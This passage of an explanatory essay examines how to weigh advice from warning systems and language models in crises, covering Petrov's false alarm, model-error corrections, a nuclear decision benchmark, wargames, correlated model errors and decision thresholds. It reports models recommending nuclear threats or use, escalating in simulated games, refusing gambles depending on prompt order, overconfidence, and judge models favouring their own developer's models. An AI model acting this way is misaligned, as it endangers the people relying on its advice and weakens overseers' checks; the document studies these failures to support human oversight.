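Petrov also said that Soviet ground radar showed no missiles. This was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because he made his decision in less than five minutes. Missiles from the United States needed about half an hour to arrive, and the radars could detect them only for roughly the last 15 minutes, so they would have shown nothing yet even in a real attack. In November 1979, by contrast, the American satellites should already have detected the launches shown on the display, so the lack of any detection was strong evidence of a false alarm.

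Petrov also distrusted the computer because he knew that the system had gone into service in a hurry and was, in his word, "raw". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", which made him suspicious. A real launch had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could pass them all in those conditions. He put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

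An alert had already gone to the general staff automatically when Petrov telephoned to say it was false. Popular versions of the story wrongly suggest that he kept the alarm from his superiors. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that the leadership would have waited for the radars in any case.

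Sunlight probably caused the false alarms. Forden and colleagues calculated that, near the autumn equinox, the satellite, a Montana missile base and the sun lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite. As different clouds did so, the computer reported further launches. Anyone who had applied Bayes' rule five times, treating each report as independent evidence, would have become nearly certain of an attack from almost any prior. But all five reports had the same cause, so together they provided little more evidence than one.

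### Allowing for a model that is wrong

In the Associated Press interview that the Los Angeles Times published, Petrov said, "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was." The base-rate correction can't answer that question, because it takes the detection and false-alarm rates as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula that can:

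P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the event, A means that the model is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". A model's stated probability is only P(X | A), the chance of the event if the model is right. Suppose a model puts the chance that a dam will fail tonight at 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that the model is unsound, and the dam would then have a 20% chance of failing, the total is:

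0.1% × 95% + 20% × 5% = 1.1%

That is 11 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. With the same two doubts, a stated 10% becomes 10.5% and a stated 99.9% becomes 96%, so the correction matters mainly for extreme figures. In this example, the total stays between 1% and 96% whatever probability the model gives.

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, calls the model's own figure the internal confidence level and the corrected one the external level. His example is an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If there is even one chance in 1,000 that the model is broken, and the race would then be a toss-up, the incumbent has about one chance in 2,000 of losing. In a real example from *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at a conference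 put the chance that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support.

However, a disaster may still be unlikely when the argument against it is unsound. A safety analysis for an American collider used about 30 steps of reasoning to estimate the risk of one kind of catastrophe at below two in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues point out that even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Two researchers found a flaw in the analysis after the collider had run for five years. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. After the researchers corrected the flaw, their estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

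### Where the two figures come from

Ord and colleagues first used retractions to estimate how often arguments are unsound. Journals had retracted about one biomedical paper in 16,000, but a statistical estimate put the rate at 0.1% to 1% if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the rate of serious errors is at least this high. Hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These figures are from 2008 or earlier, and none of them concerns machine learning. They give good reason to reject a claim that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsound, but they are not a good basis for choosing between 2% and 20%.

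A stress test on past crises is more relevant. Testers can count the crises in which the model's figure was worthless, add one, and divide by the total number of crises plus two. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which prevents a short, clean record from giving a chance of zero. With no failures in 12 crises, the estimated chance that the figure will be worthless in the next one is 1 in 14, or about 7%.

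If a system has no record of its own, its chance of being unsound can be estimated from comparable models. At least three of the eight supply-chain models that Lee followed through the pandemic failed badly, which gives a 4 in 10 chance by the same rule. If the dam model had a 40% chance of being unsound, the total probability would be 8% instead of 1.1%. An estimate from ordinary times may therefore be far too low in a crisis.

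A system's output can also change the estimated probability that the system is faulty. Suppose a working warning system would report an attack on one night in 1,000, and a faulty one on one night in ten. If the chance of a fault was 5% beforehand, Bayes' rule raises it to 84% after the system reports an attack. Petrov's suspicion of an alert that looked too good follows the same logic.

The base rate, adjusted for evidence that does not depend on the model, is the natural starting point for estimating the risk if the model is unsound. For example, an engineer might find that one in five dams with similar cracks and water levels failed. The true risk may be higher, because the conditions that make a model unsound, such as an unprecedented flood, are often dangerous in themselves.

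It also helps to look separately for errors in the background theory, the particular model built on it, and the calculations, a distinction Ord and colleagues make. If these are 98%, 95% and 99% likely to be adequate, the whole is 92% likely to be sound, which leaves an 8% chance of error. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were calculation failures, caused by faults in data and hardware. The Soviet satellite alarm was a failure of the model, which did not allow for sunlight reflecting off clouds. The designers of a 1954 US nuclear test made a similar error. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

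### The Soviet computer model of the risk of attack

An error in a model's theory is the hardest kind to notice, because the data and the arithmetic can both be right. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model called VRYAN to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, VRYAN combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and about 200 people kept its data up to date. It fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was 45.

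VRYAN measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. The analysts inferred the risk of attack from its score by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior. The score may have been fairly accurate. When American analysts ran similar simulations, they found that Soviet forces hit by a surprise attack could have delivered only about a quarter of the warheads their plans required. But a country can be vulnerable for years without anyone intending to attack it. If the assumption was wrong, better data would have made the score more precise without correcting the false warning.

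Soviet intelligence reports from abroad had a related weakness. According to the CIA (1997), Soviet services went on alert in 1981 and began a collection programme called RYAN to watch for American preparations for an attack. Officers told to look for signs of war will probably find some, even if they report honestly, because many such signs also occur in peacetime. If a sign appears before 90% of wars but also in 60% of ordinary months, then by Bayes' rule seeing it multiplies the odds of war by only 1.5. An analyst who counts alarming reports without asking how common they are in peacetime will greatly overestimate the danger.

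It isn't clear how much VRYAN influenced Soviet leaders, who received its results every month. The Board found no sign that they tied military plans to the score, but suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to men who had mostly trained as engineers. A leader who believed the score would have started from a higher prior probability of attack when a satellite alarm arrived, and so would have been more likely to believe it.

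The Board was just as critical of American analysts. In 1984 the analysts had stated "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of war, and had dismissed statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board concluded that the fear was real and recommended setting out each major interpretation with a rough probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. The President would then still have seen the less likely explanation. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war in 1983, as the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes.

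### Are the numbers arbitrary, and where does the doubt stop?

The obvious objection to the formula is that people have to guess two of its three inputs. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* points out that not knowing a probability does not constrain its true value, which could be one in 100 or one in a million, and that any error in the guess carries through to the final answer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested estimates from experts, and have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. Leaving out the second term is also a guess, because it assumes the chance of error is exactly zero.

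Both points are right, so it makes sense to try a range of values. The table shows the corrected risk for the dam for which the model's estimate was 0.1%.

| Chance the model is unsound | 1% risk if unsound | 20% risk if unsound | 50% risk if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 4.1% | 10% |

The differences between these guesses matter only when the threshold for evacuating the valley lies within their range, as 1% does. The table then shows which of the two figures is more worth checking. At a threshold of 15%, none of the guesses justifies evacuation, and at 0.05% they all do. Because people can easily adjust a guess to fit a decision already made, an agency should write down its estimate of unsoundness before a crisis.

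Correcting for doubt about the model raises a stated risk of 0.1%, because that figure has very little room to fall, and lowers a stated risk near 100%. This answers a second objection, that doubt only makes a figure less certain and could lower the risk as easily as raise it. The objection is true in general, but not for figures near either extreme.

The third objection is that the doubt never ends. If the model may be wrong, so may the correction, and so may the doubt about the correction. Ord and colleagues accept that this applies to their own paper and calculate its effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and that the model's figure should stand. For the dam, the answer is 90% of 0.1% plus 10% of 1.1%, or about 0.2%, which is still double the model's figure. Each further round of doubt of this kind averages existing figures, so the answer always stays between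 0.1% and 1.1%.

The argument also doesn't forbid every action that might conceivably end in disaster. Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. In a real crisis, the same doubt applies to the case for acting. An officer who argues that a warning system might be wrong when it reports no attack has to allow the same chance of error when it reports one.

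A more practical danger is that people will unknowingly correct the same estimate more than once. If an analyst raises the dam's risk from 0.1% to 1.1% and passes on only the result, a commander who applies the same formula will get about 2%. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping corrected and uncorrected figures separate and usually reporting the uncorrected one, so that others can combine it with their own evidence. The simplest approach for an agency is to record both.

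## Asking again and asking other models

Correcting advice for base rates and model error takes figures that users of a language model seldom have, such as its false-alarm rate. But they can always ask the question again. If the recommendation changes although nothing relevant has, the first answer depended partly on chance or on how somebody phrased the question. A team can check this in four steps:

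1. Repeat the exact question about ten times, each in a new session so that the model has no access to its earlier answers.
2. List the options in a different order, because models can favour a position on the list.
3. Reword the question without changing any facts.
4. Swap the countries, or replace them with others.

At each step, the team counts how often the answer matches the original. Suppose a model recommends boarding a ship in nine of ten repeats and in eight of ten with the options reordered, but in only four of ten after rewording. Repeats alone would have made the advice look stable. If the advice changes when the countries are swapped, the result is harder to interpret, since a country's arsenal or doctrine can be a good reason for different advice. The team should look for the fact that justifies the difference and distrust the advice if it can't find one.

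A few identical answers are weak evidence that a model answers consistently. If a model gives its usual answer 80% of the time, five runs will all match about a third of the time. After five identical answers, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the model gives that answer more than about 55% of the time. After 20, the figure is 86%.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran most of these checks on a large scale. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The rest covered arms control, intervening against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. Filling in different countries and adding sentences about the situation turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese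 developers answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. It gave the same recommendation in all five runs on 43% of these prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

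| Model | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The options appeared in a new random order each time, so these figures reflect both chance and any effect of order. Order seems to have mattered little in the escalation scenarios, where models picked each position in the list 17% to 23% of the time (20% would show no preference). In the arms-control scenarios, which had two options, Llama picked the second one 65% of the time. Agreement was higher outside the escalation scenarios: 65% on arms control, 63% on intervening against another state's programme, and 99% on whether to seek nuclear weapons, where models almost always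 advised against it.

The share of escalation answers that involved nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%), so consistency was not a sign of restraint. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear recommendations came from prompts that produced non-nuclear recommendations in other runs, so someone who asked once could easily have received either.

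Changing the country had a larger effect than adding alarming sentences. On average across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers to North Korea, 20% of those to Pakistan and 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. The alarming sentences described the state's survival as at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Adding them increased the share of nuclear options by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

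The benchmark has no correct answers and no human experts took it for comparison, so it can't show which model gives the best advice or whether experts would be more consistent than the models. The fixed options are another limit. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options did not allow. The prompts were all single questions in English, and newer versions of several of the models have since appeared.

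Advice in a model's own words may be even less stable. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) describes models that recommended courses of action with little or nothing in common. For most of the models studied, rewording the prompt could change the advice more than running the same prompt again.

### Simulated crises

A single question also leaves out how a crisis develops. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing.

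GPT-5.2 reached that level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Still, a team that normally asks for advice without mentioning a deadline should check whether adding one changes the answer. The most extreme results also need careful interpretation, because in two of the three cases where a model reached all-out nuclear war, the simulation had imitated an accident by randomly escalating the model's choice.

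Nuclear use was far more common in these games than in the benchmark, and the number of turns explains only part of the difference. A 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would add up to about 28% over a typical game of 16 turns. The models were also playing to win against an opponent, which may explain some of the rest and makes the games a poor guide to what the same models would advise a cautious government.

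Jensen and colleagues summarise two earlier studies from 2024. In wargames between invented nations, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

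### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is easy when there are five options. Free-form answers rarely match word for word, even when they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. Their software collects about ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

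semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a team asks a model ten times who controls an airfield. Seven answers, in various wordings, name the rebels, two name the army and one says nobody does. The semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 bits if they all differed. For a long report, the software first splits the text into separate claims and writes questions that each claim would answer.

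Across 30 combinations of older models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 79%, compared with 69% for entropy that ignored meaning. Grouping answers by meaning sometimes goes wrong, as when a full date and the year alone were treated as different answers.

Agreement between repeated answers also seems a better guide than stated confidence. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open reasoning models on maths and factual questions. Agreement with 100 repeats had a discrimination of 84%, against 64% for the models' stated confidence. Software can count how many of the 100 answers agree, which few teams could do by reading them in a crisis.

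### Consistent answers that are wrong

Repeating a question shows how strongly a model favours an answer, but that answer may still be false. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time, giving a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with such errors. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, found that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which every repeat agreed were wrong. They tried to detect these errors using the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities. Discrimination between right and wrong unanimous answers was 59% to 67%, which is better than chance but weak.

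In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the first. Semantic entropy's discrimination was 36% to 54% on these errors, about chance or worse, and 82% to 92% on the others. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. If the same is true of newer models, asking again will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

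Rewording a question can expose some errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that a model corrects when the question is reworded from those that recur in every wording. If rewording produces the right answer, the model already had the information. Otherwise, the correction has to come from another source.

### Three advisers

Asking other models helps more when they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and staff follow the majority. If the models' errors are independent, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three always give the same answer, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one model.

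Real models fall between these extremes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) treat each adviser's judgment of a case as the sum of a part shared by all the advisers and a part of its own. The correlation is the fraction of the variation that comes from the shared part. The middle column of the table uses a correlation of 0.6, about the average they measured between open models from different families.

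| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51% | 63% | 80% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 6.4% | 20% |
| Majority right | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| Right when unanimous | 98.5% | 91% | 80% |
| Majority right when split two to one | 80% | 65% | never split |

Shared errors are most misleading when all the advisers agree, because the advice then looks strongest. Three independent advisers who agree are wrong 1.5% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.6 they are wrong 9% of the time. Petrov's five missile reports, which all had the same cause, were an extreme case of shared error. However, at a correlation of 0.6, requiring unanimity would set aside 30% of cases, and the majority would have been right in about two-thirds of those.

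Adding more advisers helps little. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would reach the wrong majority on about 14% of questions, because the shared part of their judgment would mislead most of them at once. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent advisers a group of n is worth, judged by how much its share of votes varies:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

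Here γ is the correlation between the advisers' results, each scored as right or wrong. In the example it is about 0.37, lower than the correlation of 0.6 between their underlying judgments. Three advisers are then equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 2.7.

The example also assumes that the advisers are equally good. If one is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right only 89% of the time, even if their errors are independent, so staff would do better to follow the best adviser alone.

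### How often models make the same mistake

Li and Hai had 28 models accept or reject items in four tasks with known answers: checking facts, checking maths solutions, reviewing code and spotting popular misconceptions. When they asked the same model again, the median correlation between runs was 1.00, and taking the majority answer from three runs barely helped. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports a similar result for models predicting how individuals would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs was no more accurate than using one. Models can therefore vary in their advice on nuclear policy and still repeat their mistakes on questions with definite answers.

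Different models also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

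In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not show which one to believe.

Forecasts show a similar pattern, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. The 0.77 overstates how similar the models' judgments are, because their errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly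 correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

Other results are more encouraging. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve problems separately, then used their majority answer to choose among 12 solutions that one of them, Qwen3, had written. On 30 problems from a 2024 maths competition, this picked a correct solution 57% of the time, the highest rate possible with those solutions. The rate was 37% when using Qwen3's own most common answer and 30% when having a single model score the solutions. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between models' consistent errors. Only 9.6% of one Qwen model's consistent errors were also consistent errors of a larger Llama model.

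The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A wrong answer to a maths problem can be almost any number, so models that make different mistakes seldom give the same one. In Liu's tests, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer to any of the 60 problems from that competition's 2024 and 2025 editions. They did so on 4% of a set of olympiad maths problems, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of a set of general questions with up to ten options. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers match. Many crisis questions, such as whether an attack is under way, are yes-or-no questions, so agreement on them is weak evidence. A team can learn more by asking each model which unit is moving, where it is going and when it will arrive, because models are less likely to agree on such details by chance.

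### What makes a second opinion informative

Choosing models from different companies can help, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide to independence. They measured how differently 38 models structure their text by compressing pairs of responses together, since similar texts compress better. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally accurate groups. The gain is small, and Tieman and Markou suggest that current models may be too alike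 for a larger one.

Getting different data probably helps more than asking a different model. If an intelligence report is mistaken, a new satellite pass or a telephone call to someone at the scene can reveal the mistake, whereas a second model summarising the same report cannot. In November 1979, American displays showed a false attack, and satellites and radars exposed the error. A second model reading the same displays would have added almost nothing.

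A different method is a useful check because it tends to fail in different conditions. The AI weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested missed many of the same record-breaking events, so a physics-based forecast was a better check on one of them than another AI model. For a language model's advice, the alternative could be a base rate, a simple statistical model or an analyst working from the original reports. People may still make the same errors as language models, which learned from human writing. Spiro found that language models' biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT appeared (a correlation of 0.87), although five topics are too few to be conclusive.

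The second adviser should also answer before learning what the first one said. Liu's models had no access to one another's work, so a mistake by one could not influence the rest. Asking a model to review an existing answer is a weaker check, because a reviewer that shares the mistake will approve it. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company. Debate can make matters worse; in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, both sides grew more confident. People can be influenced in the same way, so an analyst asked for a second opinion should receive the evidence without the model's recommendation.

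An agency can measure how independent its advisory systems are by running them on the same past cases. If two systems are each wrong on 20 of 100 cases, independent errors would make both wrong on about four. If both are wrong on the same ten, the second system will miss half of the first one's mistakes. The agency should test each pair it might use on cases that resemble the crisis it expects, because two systems that err separately on routine cases may still fail together on unfamiliar ones.

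## Deciding whether to act, wait or set the advice aside

Once a team has corrected the system's probability and sought whatever second opinions time allows, someone has to decide whether to act on the advice, wait for more information or set the advice aside. The choice depends on how likely the advice is to be right and how much harm would follow if it were wrong.

### The action threshold

Suppose a navy must decide whether to board a ship that a system has identified as carrying weapons. If the advice is right, boarding gains 1 unit of value. If it is wrong, boarding loses L units. Leaving the ship alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that the advice is right, the expected value of boarding is:

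p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the action threshold.

| Loss from a wrong action (L), if a right one gains 1 | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| 1/99 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 99 | 99% |

The threshold depends only on the stakes, not on how good the system is. If a necessary evacuation does 99 times as much good as a needless one does harm, officials should evacuate whenever the probability that it is needed is above 1%. The formula also gives the stakes that a threshold implies. An officer who insists on 99% certainty before boarding is implying that one wrong boarding does as much harm as 99 right ones do good, and colleagues can ask whether the officer really believes that.

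Both the gain and the loss are relative to doing nothing. If the weapons would kill people if they arrived, the gain from boarding includes preventing those deaths. If including them raised the gain from 1 to 5 while the loss from a wrong boarding stayed at 10, L would be 10/5 = 2 and the threshold would fall from 91% to 67%.

### What overconfidence costs

If L = 10, the threshold is 91%. At a stated confidence of 95%, boarding appears to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. But in tests, answers given at 95% confidence were right only 80% of the time, so the true expected value is 0.80 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.2. Over 100 such ships, the navy would expect to gain 45 units but would actually lose 120, because the 80 right boardings gain 80 and the 20 wrong ones lose 200.

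Overconfidence does this damage only when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, so boarding is still the right choice at 80%, although it is worth 0.2 instead of the 0.8 the navy expected. When overconfidence does change the choice, the expected loss is:

(1 + L) × (threshold − true probability)

Here that is 11 × 10.9 percentage points, or 1.2. Underconfidence also leads to worse decisions. If answers given with 85% confidence are right 95% of the time, a navy that lets those ships go gives up 0.45 on average each time.

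For systems whose users face different stakes, Wu and colleagues devised a score that averages the calculation over every threshold from 0% to 100%. An answer given at 99% confidence adds 0.99 if it is right and subtracts about 3.6 if it is wrong, so one such error cancels nearly four right answers.

### Whether language models allow for the stakes

A team could tell a language model how serious an error would be and let the model decide whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models from 2025: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt said that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a stated penalty and abstaining scored 0. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, which raised the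 chance of being right needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%.

At the highest penalties, the models should have declined most of the hard questions, but they answered nearly all of them. Neither their abstention rate nor their stated confidence changed much as the penalty rose. Also instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. The table gives five of the models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A model scores about −1 if it gets everything wrong, 0 if it declines every question, and slightly above 0 if it answers well.

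| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decided | Score with an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All ten models improved with the outside threshold, but none did better than declining everything. GPT-5 nano came closest, probably because its confidence scores were rarely high enough for its answers to pass. Many of Qwen3-Next's wrong answers passed because they had high confidence scores. On easy school maths problems there was little to gain, and GPT-5 nano did slightly worse with the threshold because it was underconfident and some of its right answers were rejected.

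Larger models respond to the stakes, but not enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence threshold for answering written into each question. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a system that always abstained. A simple outside check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, helped at every threshold. At 50%, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

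Other experiments suggest that models can use their own confidence but match it poorly to the stakes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to choose an answer, rate its confidence and abstain if that confidence was below a stated threshold. Its confidence and the threshold affected its decisions about equally, but it abstained too often. When it was 80% confident and the threshold was only 46%, it still abstained half the time.

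Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to accepting about half the jobs, the share it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Wang and colleagues found that models ignore higher penalties, and this experiment does not conflict with that because its penalty never changed.

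The task also differed, because Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the threshold directly, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from the penalty. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected value as separate steps.

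The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains much more than the stakes do. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models at a threshold of 75%. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered the same question at a higher one. A team therefore can't conclude from frequent abstentions that a model is weighing the risks.

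Newer commercial models have similar problems. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. On one task, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt and 1% of the time when the certain outcome came first. Expected value did not explain the pattern of refusals.

Models also differ in how readily they commit to an answer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on 1,586 cancer-care questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave unsafe advice or committed too early on about 21% of them, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven, which included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hospital that upgraded from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could therefore have lowered its threshold for action without anyone deciding to.

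### Letting people set the threshold

The system should supply a probability, and people should set the threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error would be, which is a value judgment that the responsible officials should make openly and preferably before the crisis. Staff or simple software can then compare the probability with the threshold. In Moon's tests, models answered 46% of questions when an outside threshold of 50% was applied to their corrected confidence, compared with 7% when the "I abstain" instruction left the decision to the models. All 12 models scored higher with the outside threshold.

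This rule fails if the probability is wrong, as the scores on Humanity's Last Exam show. A correction to the probability can also stop working when the questions change. Moon corrected the models' confidence on one set of factual questions and applied a 75% threshold to another. The models answered 29% of the new questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. An agency's correction based on routine incidents could fail in the same way in a crisis.

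The rule also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the ship carries weapons, a 9% chance that it is an innocent merchant vessel and a 1% chance that it belongs to a nuclear power that would retaliate. If boarding it would gain 1 unit in the first case, lose 5 in the second and lose 200 in the third, the expected value is 0.90 − 0.45 − 2.00 = −1.55. The 1% possibility outweighs the other two combined, but the team would miss it if they were given only the 90% figure. When errors differ this much in harm, the team needs a probability for each serious possibility.

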